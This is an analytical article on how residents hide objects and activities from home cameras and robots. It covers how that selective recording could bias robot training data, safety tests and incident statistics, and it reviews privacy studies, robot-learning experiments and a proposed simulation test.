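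Oulasvirta added that these adjustments "made the home fragile". An unexpected social event could disrupt the new routines or make them impossible for a while. Suppose someone changes clothes in the one corner of their flat that the camera can't see, and a friend turns up needing a place to sleep. The resident would notice the camera again that night, even if they had sounded relaxed in the last questionnaire.

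The researchers' explanation is plausible, but people's reports could also have plateaued because they were bored with the subject. Telling the two apart would require knowing how often people hid things in each month of the study. The cameras can't show this, because people were avoiding them. The second camera solved this problem in Indiana, but in a real home people could hide from a second camera too.

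The results also may not hold for other households. The participants had answered an online advertisement, and people who can't stand cameras are unlikely to answer one like that, which suggests that other households would have hidden more. But the participants also got little from the sensors, and someone whose robot does the laundry might put up with more than they did.

Residents can learn the fixed blind spots of a wall camera, but a robot's camera moves around the home. Hiding from a robot may therefore depend more on timing, such as waiting until it is charging or has gone home.

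### Montpellier: the occupants who stopped

The best evidence that hiding fades comes from a flat in Montpellier, where four pairs of students each lived for an academic year between 2018 and 2022. More than 70 sensors tracked movement, energy use and interactions with objects. *The paradox of privacy protection* (Roques, Vidal and colleagues, 2025) draws on monthly interviews with the eight students, 48 in total, and on their logbooks.

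The researchers used a distinction from the psychology of stress between acting on the source of a problem and changing how one feels about it. The occupants began by acting. Béa left parts of the flat unheated and put up with being a little cold, though she had always liked to be warm. Flo swept the floor and did the dishes when he didn't feel like it, because he knew someone was observing him and a mess would look bad. While living there alone during a Covid lockdown, he felt he could hear the sensors, and he went to stay with his family for a week.

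That was in December 2020. By February Flo had stopped behaving like a perfect human being because he was tired of it. The others gave up in much the same way each year, deciding that the data weren't so sensitive after all or that resistance was useless. "Our data are collected whatever we do," said Dany. Some eventually forgot about the sensors. The occupants still expressed worries in interviews throughout the year, but the researchers conclude that they no longer did anything to protect themselves.

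Like the Helsinki study, this one has a small and unusual sample. The occupants paid no rent, which gave them a strong reason to accept the sensors. The researchers had also turned away applicants who scored high on neuroticism, a personality trait associated with stress and anxiety, and so probably excluded some of the people most likely to keep hiding. They say they studied actual behaviour, but they relied on the occupants' accounts, even though the flat was recording behaviour all the time. It would have been useful to check, for example, whether Flo's floor did get dirtier in February.

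The two studies' findings may differ partly because they looked at different habits. Much of what the Montpellier occupants stopped doing was extra housework to appear tidy to researchers they couldn't see. That takes effort every day, whereas taking a phone call on the balcony takes very little, and a person can keep doing it for years without thinking of it as self-protection.

The two results may also differ because hiding worked better in one place than the other. In Helsinki, people could find a spot out of view or go to a café. In Montpellier, there was little point in avoiding one sensor when there were dozens more, and the occupants came to feel powerless. Perhaps people kept up the kinds of hiding that were easy and effective and dropped the rest. That would explain both results, but two studies with twenty participants between them, in different countries and with different equipment,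 are not enough to test this.

### Owners who forget the camera

People who install cameras themselves also try to limit what the cameras record of them. For *Surveillance On/Off*, Mäkinen (2016) interviewed Finns who had put alarm or camera systems in their homes or holiday houses, mostly to keep out burglars. The cameras sometimes made them uneasy, so they regulated their own exposure to the cameras.

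Some of them only vaguely understood what they were regulating. A 64-year-old woman described sitting on the sofa and suddenly remembering that a camera was pointing at her. She and her companion weren't entirely sure whether it filmed all the time or only after an alarm. Other owners didn't know whether the company that supplied the system could see the pictures.

People who have forgotten a camera can look to a researcher as if they have accepted it, and the effect on the data is the same until they remember. But they can remember suddenly, as the woman on the sofa did. She had presumably behaved naturally until then, and might have got up and moved if she had been sure the camera was on.

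Mäkinen found several of her interviewees through an online forum where people discuss how they use their cameras, so they were probably more interested in cameras than most owners. They had also chosen to have the cameras, unlike many of the people who were filmed.

### Children and parents

People may want to hide from someone they live with. Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024), in *Our business, not the robot's*, asked parents and children at a science museum in Indiana about a robot that might one day live with them: Haru, a tabletop prototype from the Honda Research Institute. They read out short stories in which Haru saw or heard something in a child's home, and asked whether it was okay for the robot to remember it, act on it or tell someone. Eight families came, and the researchers analysed the answers of six.

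Parents and children first answered separately and agreed on about half the questions. The children said yes significantly more often. When each family then had to settle on a joint answer, it was usually closer to the parent's. In stories set in a child's bedroom, the joint answer matched the parent's original answer 64% of the time and the child's 20% of the time. If real families decide the same way, the privacy settings in a child's room will mostly reflect what the parents want.

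In one story, a girl called Ellie takes an extra cookie, and her parents ask the robot Haru whether she did. One daughter thought it was fine for Haru to tell, but her mother said, "A robot doesn't need to tattle on you." She wanted to hear the truth from her daughter. Another mother said that the cookie was the child's business. Both mothers were protecting their child's chance to keep a secret or to own up to it.

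In another story, the robot Haru helps with the hiding. It hears a boy named Fred coming down the hall and tells his sibling Sam to put Fred's toy car back before Fred comes in. One father thought this should be Sam's responsibility, but relented when his son liked the idea. One family member can therefore see the robot as a witness while another sees it as a lookout, and what a child hides from it may depend on how the child sees it.

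These were conversations about made-up situations, and the researchers didn't observe any hiding. The children were also roughly of primary-school age, so we can learn little from the study about teenagers, who may have more to hide and less patience with a parent's answer.

### Workers and guests

A nanny has less freedom than a child in some ways, because she can lose her job. Frik and colleagues interviewed 25 childcare workers in American homes about their employers' cameras. Some cameras were there to watch the nanny, while others recorded her incidentally. The workers' opinions of the cameras, and whether they felt able to set conditions on how employers used the footage, depended on the balance of power between them and the family.

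Power probably also affects how people hide. An owner can unplug a camera without explaining it to anyone. If a nanny hangs a cloth over it, her employer may see the black picture on a phone and ask what she was doing. It is safer for her to step into the hall for a private call or avoid saying anything she wouldn't want her employer to hear. Her hiding would then leave no obvious trace in the data, while the owner's would show up as an outage. The interviews support the claim that power affects how people hide, but the difference in traces is an inference.

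There is even less evidence about guests. The Indiana participants felt slightly less comfortable about having friends over when they imagined a device in the house, but the drop was too small to mean much. If hosts act on this discomfort, they may invite fewer people, and a robot in the home would then record fewer visitors even though none had hidden from it.

### What people say and what they do

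Researchers have long noticed that people who say they worry about privacy often do little to protect it, a pattern they call the privacy paradox. Roques and colleagues review several explanations, including that people overestimate the benefits of sharing data or get tired of protecting their privacy. They also cite the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who denies that there is a paradox. He argues that a worry about privacy is general, while behaviour is a decision about one piece of information in one situation, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

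They argue that the gap between worry and action opens over time. The Montpellier occupants worried and acted on it in their first months in the flat. Later they still worried somewhat but had stopped acting. A survey of the same occupants would therefore have found no paradox in October but one in May. This explanation would reconcile the conflicting studies, but it depends on the occupants having really stopped acting on their worries.

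In the Indiana results, hiding and reported unease differed widely even within an afternoon. Of the six people with the stationary robot, only one hid any of the party preparations. Yet as a group they became almost as uneasy as the camera group about having sex in front of the device. Solove's point applies here, since party preparations and sex are different kinds of secret. A designer would conclude that people hardly mind a stationary robot if they counted only the hiding, or expect people to cover it if they read only the questionnaire.

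Recent studies of robots have mostly collected opinions. Bell and colleagues argue that social robots threaten privacy more than ordinary smart-home devices do, because they collect so much data, resemble people and can act on their surroundings. In the Indiana study, fewer people hid from the robots than from the camera, though the numbers were small. People may well describe a robot as more threatening in an interview but forget about it when they are busy with a task such as icing a cupcake.

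Larger surveys have the same limitation. *Living in a Glass House*, for example, is a survey of 475 people about which activities they would not want recorded at home, and in which rooms. It also points out that an eavesdropper can infer private activities such as showering from the wireless signals of ordinary home sensors. Covering a camera would not prevent this, and many people who cover one would not know they were still exposed.

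None of these studies observed people living with a robot or smart speaker on sale in 2025 or 2026, and none measured hiding across a large number of homes. Researchers saw the hiding themselves only in the Indiana experiment, which is fourteen years old and used a webcam on a box. A company such as Tau, whose robots come by appointment, could run a better study quite cheaply. It could pay some customers to photograph their kitchen the evening before a visit and again just before the robot arrives, keep the photographs, and report only how many things they had moved and why. The study would still miss people who refused to take part, who may have the most to hide.

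### Rate, persistence and selectivity

One in three people hid something during half an hour in Indiana, and eleven in twelve changed their behaviour during the Helsinki study. These figures don't conflict, because a longer study gives each participant more chances to hide something, and doing so once is enough to count as a hider. A man who takes one ten-minute call on the balcony each day is a hider in every study, but he leaves nearly all of the day's footage intact. For robot data, the share of time or of objects that a household keeps out of view would be more useful, but none of the three studies gives that figure.

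How long hiding lasts probably depends on the product. If people keep up whatever is easy and effective, hiding from a visiting robot should last fairly well, because the booking reminds them to do it and clearing a counter takes two minutes. A robot that stays in the home is more like the Montpellier flat, since nobody can stay on guard all day, and its owners may well relax after a few months. Their settings could remain in place, though, because an owner who marks the study as off-limits in the first week has to change the setting to reopen it, and may never get round to it, even after they have stopped caring.

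The evidence is strongest on what people want to keep from sensors. Participants in both Indiana and Helsinki mentioned sex and nudity, though the two groups were about fifty years apart in age, and those in Helsinki also minded having their conversations logged. This supports the idea that home recordings leave out particular kinds of activity rather than a little of everything. The loss may not matter much for a cleaning robot, but a robot meant to help a frail person wash would lack recordings of the activity it has to learn.

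The evidence that people hide objects is much weaker. The only objects researchers have seen people hide from a robot or a camera are party supplies. The Indiana participants said they would feel 0.7 of a point less comfortable doing their finances near a device, which is suggestive but could be due to chance. Families may routinely clear away medicines and bank letters before a robot arrives, but this is still only a reasonable guess.

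## Does hiding distort what robots learn?

No study has compared a robot policy trained on everything in a group of homes with one trained only on what the households chose to show. The distortion in the data can be worked out by arithmetic, but its effect on a robot's behaviour has to be inferred. The best evidence comes from experiments that altered the training data in other ways, such as leaving people out or adding more homes.

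### The arithmetic of selective recording

Suppose that some feature, such as medicine lying on the floor, occurs in a share *p* of the scenes a robot could film. Households allow recording with probability *a* when the feature is present and *b* when it is absent. Out of all possible scenes, a share *pa* reaches the robot's maker with the feature visible, and a share (1 − *p*)*b* arrives without it. The feature's share of the data is therefore

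*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 floor scenes contain medicine, so *p* is 5%. If households allow recording of 20% of the medicine scenes and 90% of the others, the maker receives 10 scenes with medicine and 855 without, so medicine appears in about 1.2% of the data. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often people pick up their pills before a robot comes.

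Collecting more data doesn't correct the estimate. From 10,000 scenes, the maker would receive 100 with medicine and 8,550 without, so medicine would still appear in about 1.2% of the scenes received. The 95% confidence interval would narrow from roughly 0.6–2.1% to 0.95–1.4%, making an engineer who trusted it more confident in the estimate, even though both intervals exclude the true figure of 5%.

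The error depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If households withheld 80% of everything, the maker would receive 10 medicine scenes and 190 others, and medicine's share would again be 5%. A family that turns the robot away on most days for no particular reason therefore distorts the proportions less than a family that always lets it in but puts the pills away first.

The formula counts a withheld scene as missing, but people can also pick up the medicine and let the robot film the bare floor. If that happened in all 40 withheld medicine scenes, and households then allowed recording at the usual rate of 90%, the maker would receive 36 extra scenes of clean floor. Medicine's share of the recorded scenes would drop only slightly, to 1.1%, but those 36 scenes would all show floors where pills had been lying shortly before.

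### Weighting the scenes that survive

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for selectively missing data, called inverse-probability weighting. Applied here, it weights each recorded scene by 1 divided by the probability that it was recorded, so the kinds of scenes people usually hide count more when they are recorded, to make up for the missing ones.

| | Scenes in the homes | Scenes recorded | Weight of each | Weighted total |
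|---|---|---|---|---|
| With medicine | 50 | 10 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 50 |
| Without medicine | 950 | 855 | 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11 | 950 |
| Share with medicine | 5% | 1.2% | | 5% |

The correction recovers the true share exactly. An engineer could apply it by feeding each medicine scene to the training software 4.5 times as often as any other scene.

The engineer has to know the 20% figure to make this correction. Someone who guessed 50% would give each medicine scene a weight of 2 and get a share of 2.1%, while someone who guessed 10% would get 9.5%. The engineer can't tell from the footage which guess is right, because the ten recorded scenes look the same whether they came from 20 homes with medicine on the floor or from 100. KTVU reported that Tau collects off-limits instructions and deletion requests, which would help it estimate how often customers exclude a room. But Tau would have no such record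 of a customer picking up a pill bottle before the visit.

If households never allow a kind of scene to be filmed, the method fails completely. The weight would be 1 divided by zero, and there would be no footage to apply it to.

Weighting can also correct how often a category appears but still misrepresent which items are in it. People may leave vitamins out and hide antidepressants. The weighted data would then contain medicine in 5% of scenes, but nearly all of it would be vitamins.

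### Shares, counts and variety

A cleaning robot needs to handle medicine correctly, not estimate how common it is, so the number and variety of examples may matter more than their share of the data. Collecting ten times as much data leaves the share at 1.2% but gives the robot 100 medicine scenes instead of 10. Hiding therefore looks less harmful than the formula suggests, provided the extra examples are as useful as the lost ones.

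*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tested how much extra examples help with simple tasks, mainly pouring water from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. They varied the number of places, the number of objects and the number of demonstrations in each place.

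The gap between the policy's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects, so each doubling of variety closed about the same fraction of the remaining gap. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. Scores levelled off at about 400 total demonstrations with 8 places, each with its own object, and at about 1,600 with 32 places. Policies trained on 32 places with 50 demonstrations in each succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects.

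If learning to handle pill bottles is like learning to handle computer mice, a robot's skill depends mainly on how many different homes it sees bottles in. A family that leaves one out every week adds little after the first few visits. Suppose each medicine scene in the example comes from a different home, so that hiding cuts the number of useful homes from 50 to 10. The mouse task gives a rough estimate of the effect. The policy scored 0.933 out of 1 after training in 32 places, and the researchers predicted that it would need 1,191 to reach 0.99. On that curve, cutting the number of places to a fifth slightly more than doubles the gap between the policy's score and a perfect one. A maker could make up for the hiding by visiting five times as many homes, so the data would be more expensive but the robot could still learn the skill, except with items that nobody lets it see.

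The pattern is similar for whole chores. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that the company Physical Intelligence trained on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in about 100 homes, plus much more data from other robots and the web. The researchers trained versions on 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, with the same number of distinct samples each time, and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms on putting dishes in the sink, packing a drawer, putting away laundry and making a bed. Scores generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as a control trained on the test homes.

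Without the other data, even a policy trained on the test homes did much worse. Training in more locations made the robot better at picking out a named object, but it improved more slowly on categories missing from its robot training data than on familiar ones. Leaving out the web data hurt it most on the unfamiliar categories. This is good evidence that a robot can recognise objects a household hides from it, since it can learn from the web what a pill bottle looks like. But the test scored the robot on picking the object up and putting it in a drawer or a sink, and a robot that recognises a pill bottle may still not know to leave it alone.

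In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) trained models on first-person recordings of people folding clothes in 1 to 16 scenes. Once the models had a moderate amount of data, adding new scenes helped more than recording more in old ones. The researchers measured how well the models predicted human hand movements in unseen scenes, and have not yet confirmed the result on robots.

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports that varying one aspect of the training data, such as scenes or objects, mostly helps a robot handle new variations of that same aspect. Training on one object, a box, in 16 scenes instead of one raised success with that box in unseen scenes by 31 or 36.5 percentage points, depending on the training method. With unseen objects, both methods at first did worse than the policy they had started from, and only one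 recovered as the number of scenes grew. If this holds for homes, a robot would learn more about handling pill bottles from a few dozen kitchens that have one in view than from a thousand that don't.

### Hazards missing from the recordings

The closest thing to a test of hiding is an experiment that left people out of some of the training recordings. In *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), operators controlled a pair of robot arms at a table shared with a person. In one task, the robot sorted cans while the person sorted other rubbish. The same operators also recorded the robot's part of the work with no one else at the table. The researchers trained two existing models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, on about 200 recordings of each kind per task and ran every resulting policy 20 times beside a person.

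Policies trained at an empty table could do the chore but collided with the person much more often. The π0.5 policy trained with people present drew back all 92 times the person's arm entered its space. When the researchers added a second person, it avoided a collision 44 out of 46 times. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time, which never occurs in the training data.

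Something similar could happen with medicine, sleeping teenagers or anything else that households keep out of view. But the comparison is imperfect, because the robot in the experiment needed examples of both the hazard and a good response to it. In an early version, the operators paused when the person reached across the table, and the trained policy kept colliding with people. It learned to avoid them only after the operators were told to pull the arms back. Tau's operators can't demonstrate a good response to spilled pills, because they don't handle medication.

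Song and colleagues filled the gap without entering anyone's house, using 164 hours of recordings of about ten paid employees in a single laboratory. This weakens the case for the open home. However, they knew what to record because everyone knows that homes contain people, and they might not think of a less obvious hazard.

### Tidy rooms taken as normal

A robot can also learn something false when people hide things. Suppose households pick up pills, banknotes and hearing aids before a visit but leave crumbs and sweet wrappers. In the recordings, everything on the floor is rubbish, and the operator vacuums all of it. A policy that learned to vacuum up anything small on the floor would match the training data perfectly, and would go wrong only in homes where someone had forgotten to pick up things they wanted to keep.

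Ravi Rajalingam, who runs the data company Objectways, worries that a robot cleaning a playroom could mistake a baby for a doll and put the baby in a bin (Yang, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, CNN). Parents who keep the baby out of shot but leave the dolls on the floor would make that mistake more likely, though nobody has tested this.

Policies learn regularities of this kind. In one of Song and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to put bread into whichever container a person pointed at. When no one was at the table, the policy trained only on recordings with people waited for a gesture, even though its written instruction already named the container. Training on recordings with and without people solved the problem and gave the highest success rates in both situations.

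Newer models are less prone to such habits. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes Physical Intelligence's later model and a test designed to go against its training data. In the recordings, robots clearing tables always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the opposite, the new model followed the instruction considerably more often than its predecessors. It also performed well on instructions of three to six steps in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it.

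The improvement depends on someone giving the instruction. A resident who knows there are pills under the table can tell the robot to leave them, or can pick them up. The danger comes when nobody remembers the pills and the robot has only its learned behavior to rely on.

### Tests that leave out the same scenes

Engineers usually set aside some recordings to check a policy before they release it. If those recordings come from the same households as the training data, the test has the same gaps.

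Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of ordinary floor scenes but only 30% of scenes with medicine. Across the 1,000 scenes of the earlier example, it would succeed about 92% of the time. On a test with the same mix of scenes as the filtered recordings, it would score about 94%, and few engineers would worry about a two-point difference. But the policy would mishandle medicine 35 times in 1,000 real scenes and only about 8 times in 1,000 test scenes. These failures barely affect the average because scenes with medicine are rare, and hiding makes them even rarer in the recordings.

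*Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning* (2026), a study from a neighbouring field, shows how much the choice of test homes can matter. Researchers trained software to detect which household appliances were running. They measured it with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many events a system catches with how many of its alarms are right. The software scored 0.548 in tests that mixed data from all the houses, but 0.447 on houses missing from the training data. The versions that scored best in the mixed tests tended to lose the most in new houses, so an engineer relying on those tests could easily have picked the wrong one. The study concerned unfamiliar houses rather than hidden objects. Testing in new homes would reveal the problem it describes, but would miss hidden medicine if the new families hid theirs too.

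Engineers can avoid this by building the test rooms themselves. Physical Intelligence already runs its comparisons in mock rooms, which have no residents to tidy up out of embarrassment.

### Blurred and masked video

Some companies alter their footage before training on it, and the effect depends on what they cover. Faces seem to matter little to a robot doing chores. Song and colleagues retrained π0.5 on the same recordings with the faces blurred and repeated all six tasks. On each task, the version trained on blurred footage matched the original or beat it by at most one trial in 20. The robot was presumably relying on arms and posture, which are still visible when faces are blurred.

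This weakens Tau's case for training on unblurred faces, at least for cleaning. Tau's case may still hold for a robot that has to notice whether someone looks confused or is in pain. *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (2023) summarises earlier work in which blurring faces had little effect on software that classifies photographs or labels the parts of a street scene, but made software that recognises human actions significantly worse.

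Covering the object a task involves has a different effect. *VLA-Trace* (2026) masked parts of the image while the robot policy π0.5 picked up objects in simulation. With nothing masked, the policy succeeded 95.8% of the time.

| Part of the image masked | Filled in with background | Blacked out | Pixelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | 7.8% | 23.0% | 50.2% |
| The robot's gripper | 64.0% | 94.8% | 89.8% |
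| The whole robot | 47.6% | 95.0% | 89.6% |

A robot will have trouble picking up an object it can't see. More surprisingly, painting something out with plausible background lowered success the most in every comparison. Blacking out the whole robot made almost no difference, while painting it out halved the success rate. On one of the ten tasks, the policy still succeeded in 52% of trials with the target painted out, perhaps because it had learned where that object usually stood.

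The masks were added after training, so the experiment doesn't show what a policy would learn from masked recordings. If training works in a similar way, a company that wants to remove a pill bottle from its footage should cover it with an obvious black box rather than use software that fills in a clean counter. A resident who puts the bottle in a drawer also leaves a clean counter in the footage, with no editing errors.

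### Paying other people to film their chores

Robot makers can also buy recordings from people who aren't their customers. The chief executive of the data company Micro1 estimated to MIT Technology Review that robot makers now spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data. Micro1 has about 4,000 people in 71 countries who film their housework with cameras strapped to their heads. Yang reports that they send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month. Micro1's head of robotics data thinks the industry probably needs billions of hours. At its present rate, Micro1 would take about 520 years to collect one billion.

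Much of this work happens in India. Dawn (2026) described a 25-year-old woman in Chennai who films herself slicing mangoes for 250 rupees (a little over two dollars) an hour. In October, Hadid (2026) reported in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India to film* that men and women across the country were doing similar work.

Such video improves robots. For *EgoScale* (2026), researchers trained a policy on more than 20,000 hours of first-person recordings before adapting it to a robot. Task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) describes a similar experiment that kept the amount of robot data fixed and increased human video in four steps from zero to 7,831 hours. Success on four real-robot tasks rose at every step.

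Human video works best with some closely matched data alongside it. *EgoScale* also used about 50 hours of human recordings made with cameras placed like the robot's, and about 4 hours from the robot itself. Punamiya and colleagues found that eight hours of varied human video helped little on its own, but two hours of it helped when combined with two hours filmed in the robot's own setting. A maker may therefore need much less footage from customers than Børnich's remarks imply, but perhaps still some.

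Bought footage may not show what customers hide, because it is selective in other ways. One limit is the list of tasks. Micro1 asks for cooking, cleaning, gardening and pet care, and its head of robotics data told Yang that the company hadn't "even gotten to human interactions". It also encourages people to film anything they would like a robot to do for them. This is a sensible way to find new chores but a poor way to find hazards, since people are unlikely to think of filming something a robot should leave alone, such as a pill bottle.

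Companies then discard much of what is recorded. Rajalingam says that only about half of the footage his contractors submit is usable. For the commercial part of *EgoVerse*, the people filming had to keep their hands in view, and reviewers kept only the stretches with a lot of object handling. They would probably cut the moment when a woman stops sweeping to work out whether the white thing on the floor is a tablet or a mint. For the last stage of training π0.5, Black and colleagues used only successful recordings below a certain length, which would exclude many visits in which something unexpected happened.

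The rules for rejecting recordings can change, though. Physical Intelligence also trained π0.7 on failures and clumsy attempts, labelling each recording for speed, quality and mistakes. The labels let engineers ask for a fast, careful performance while the model still learns from poor ones. In tests by Ai and colleagues, removing the labels made the robot perform worse, as did removing recordings of earlier models at work, some of which were poor. A recording of an operator giving up on wiping a counter, which an engineer might once have deleted, could now be worth keeping.

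Contractors who film their own homes decide what to show. A contractor working in her kitchen can put away the bank letter and send the children next door before she starts the camera. She has more control over the recording than a Tau customer does, and she gains nothing by showing her medicines. Her situation suggests that contractors hide things, but no study has measured how much. They may well care less than customers do about being seen by a company on another continent, or the pay may make up for it.

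A New York start-up called Shift instead offers free cleaning in exchange for video from head-mounted cameras, according to the OECD's *Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning in Exchange for AI Training Data*. This might attract families who would never film themselves. But they can tidy before the cleaner arrives, as they would for a robot, so the recordings may also miss what families hide from robots.

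Two sources of footage can fill each other's gaps only where they omit different things. Indian contractors may also leave out the medicines that American customers hide, and any they do film will have different packets and be in different-looking kitchens. Some buyers already pay extra for American footage because of these differences, although Yang reports that American wages can be three times those in India or Vietnam.

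### Simulated homes

Engineers can simulate any number of homes with medicine on the floor without invading anyone's privacy. Simulated training has also improved quickly. *RoMA* (2026) describes a system that generates practice environments automatically, without robot recordings or human demonstrations. Increasing the number of environments from 100 to 5,000 raised success on unfamiliar simulated tasks from 11% to 56%.

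Simulators still model the physics of grasping badly, but that matters less for hazards a robot should avoid than for objects it should handle, because a robot needs only good vision to avoid a pill bottle. Deciding what to simulate is harder. The tasks in *RoMA* involve stacking things, opening doors and drawers, putting objects into containers, arranging them and standing them upright, but none involves leaving an object alone. To simulate realistic floors, a designer would also need to know how often medicine lies on them, and customers' recordings would give a figure of 1.2%. A better figure would have to come from outside those recordings, perhaps from household surveys or injury records, which have gaps of their own.

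The exact figure may not matter for training, since engineers can deliberately overrepresent medicine in the data. Rare mishaps are harder to produce in bulk. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a simulated housework competition, found that recordings of robots recovering from errors helped a little, but its developers had no efficient way to collect them for 100 tasks.

General-purpose AI may eventually provide another source of the missing knowledge. On 14 tasks that the trained policy handled badly, the same developers tried an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which practised first and then controlled the robot. The agent averaged 0.639, against 0.108 for the policy. Such a model can already identify medicine and explain why a toddler shouldn't have it, whatever households hide from robots. But attempts took a median of 38 minutes and cost tens of dollars each,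 which is too slow and expensive for chores such as wiping a counter.

### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test could begin in a simulator such as *RoboCasa365* (2026), which offers 365 everyday tasks in 2,500 kitchens. The experimenters would put medicine on 5% of the floors and have operators demonstrate a good response to it, such as stopping and steering around it. They would then train the same model on several versions of the recordings:

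1. The complete set.
2. A set filtered as households might filter it, keeping 20% of the medicine scenes and 90% of the rest.
3. A set of the same size with the missing scenes chosen at random.
4. A set in which the medicine has gone but the scenes remain, as if someone had tidied.
5. The filtered set with weights, and the filtered set with paid or staged footage added.

The experimenters would test all the policies in the same new kitchens, with nothing hidden, and score the medicine scenes separately. Comparing the policy trained on the filtered set with the one trained on the random set would separate the effect of choosing what to hide from the effect of having less data. If the two did equally well, selective hiding would be harmless here. If the filtered one did worse, the version with paid or staged footage would show whether such footage can close the gap.

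Twenty trials per policy, the number Song and colleagues used, would be too few. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 trials of each policy in the medicine scenes alone. The experimenters should also repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can produce different policies.

The 20% and 90% would still be guesses until a company such as Tau paid customers for before-and-after photographs of their rooms. The experimenters could then repeat the test in rented flats, placing empty pill bottles where the photographs showed real ones, so nobody would have to hand over footage of anything they wanted to hide. The simulated tests, at least, would be cheap, since *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* puts the cost of a 1,000-episode evaluation at about $300.

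## Does hiding distort incident records?

Engineers who never see medicine on their customers' floors could still learn about it from injury records, because a hospital may treat a toddler who swallows a pill whether or not a robot was filming. This works only if the injury is recorded. Researchers have apparently never traced a home robot's accidents from the event to a database, so claims about how hiding affects these records are mostly inferred from how people compile them.

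### How an accident gets into a record

Suppose a woman gets up at night, trips over a robot parked outside the bathroom and cracks a rib. For the fall to be fully recorded, someone has to notice that the robot played a part, a sensor has to capture the fall, someone has to report it, and an organisation has to file it under the right heading.

Some harms are easier to miss than a cracked rib. Suppose a man hides cash inside an old newspaper, and the robot puts the newspaper in the recycling. Three weeks later he finds the money gone and suspects the cleaner. The footage shows the robot throwing away a newspaper, as it was supposed to.

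At the second step, hiding can change the apparent cause of an accident as well as the count. If the woman had turned the robot's head to the wall for the night, its joint sensors might still register a jolt, but its camera would not record her foot. An engineer could easily mistake the jolt for a sign of a balance fault and waste time looking for it.

Someone has to report a fall involving a home robot before it can appear in incident records. A woman who falls may tell her doctor only that she slipped, because mentioning the robot could lead to questions about how much she had drunk or who else was in the flat. A nanny hurt by her employer's robot may say nothing for fear of losing her job. A guest usually has no app for filing a complaint.

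Finally, a company employee or a hospital worker classifies the event. Most of the harm from deleting the footage comes after that. Tau's seven-year service record would still show that something went wrong. But if engineers suspected a year later that the robot parks too close to doorways and checked the old videos, the falls that had embarrassed people most would probably be missing.

### One hundred incidents

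Suppose 100 incidents happen in a group of homes in a year, 60 in ordinary settings such as kitchens and 40 in private ones such as bathrooms. The company records 90% of the ordinary incidents and 10% of the private ones. The next year, the same number of people get hurt in the same places, but households hide more, and the company records only 60% of the ordinary incidents.

| | Ordinary | Private | Total | Private share |
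|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents each year | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Recorded in the first year | 54 | 4 | 58 | 7% |
| Recorded in the second year | 36 | 4 | 40 | 10% |

This recording bias also reduced medicine's share of the training data. An engineer relying on the first year's record would put nearly all the safety work into kitchens. In the second year, recorded incidents fall by 31%, and a manager could sincerely attribute the drop to the latest software update.

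If households hide less after a few months, as the students in Montpellier did, the incident record will grow and the robot will seem to be getting more dangerous even if it isn't. A company could also look worse than a rival because its customers trust it enough to leave the cameras uncovered.

The percentages are invented, but American injury data from 2020 have a similar problem. The National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries* reports that emergency departments treated 18% fewer injuries involving consumer products than in 2019, and 45% fewer in April. The figures leave out people who treated themselves or went to a doctor's office, so it isn't clear whether fewer people got hurt or fewer injured people went to hospital. Visits for minor injuries such as sprains fell by over 40%, while visits for amputations stayed fairly stable. People rarely treat amputations at home, so the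 difference suggests that some people with minor injuries avoided the hospital, although a large drop in sports injuries must explain part of it.

A robot maker could run the same check cheaply. If reports of bruises fall but reports of broken bones don't, customers are probably still getting bruised but reporting it less often.

### Counting the hours

Companies usually prefer a rate to a count, and calculating one requires the hours of use. Suppose the robots worked 10,000 hours in each of the two years, 6,000 in ordinary settings and 4,000 in private ones. The true rate is one incident per 100 hours. A company that divides its recorded incidents by all 10,000 hours gets 0.58 incidents per 100 hours in the first year and 0.40 in the second.

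The robot's incident rate should be based only on the hours in which it would have recorded an incident. In the first year, these are 90% of the ordinary hours and 10% of the private ones, or 5,800 in total. In the second year, they total 4,000. With 58 recorded incidents in the first year and 40 in the second, the rate is one per 100 hours in both years. It is easy to count too many hours because a battery log includes all the time the robot is switched on, even when its head is covered.

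The correction is exact here only because both settings are equally dangerous. If the robots spent just 2,000 of their 10,000 hours in private settings and the same 40 incidents happened there, the matched rate for the first year would be 58 incidents in 7,400 hours, or 0.78 per 100 hours, which is below the true rate of 1. To recover the full 100 incidents, the company would have to calculate a separate rate for each setting, 0.75 for ordinary and 2 for private, and multiply each by all the hours the robots spent there. But the private rate is based on only four recorded incidents, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 5 per 100 hours.

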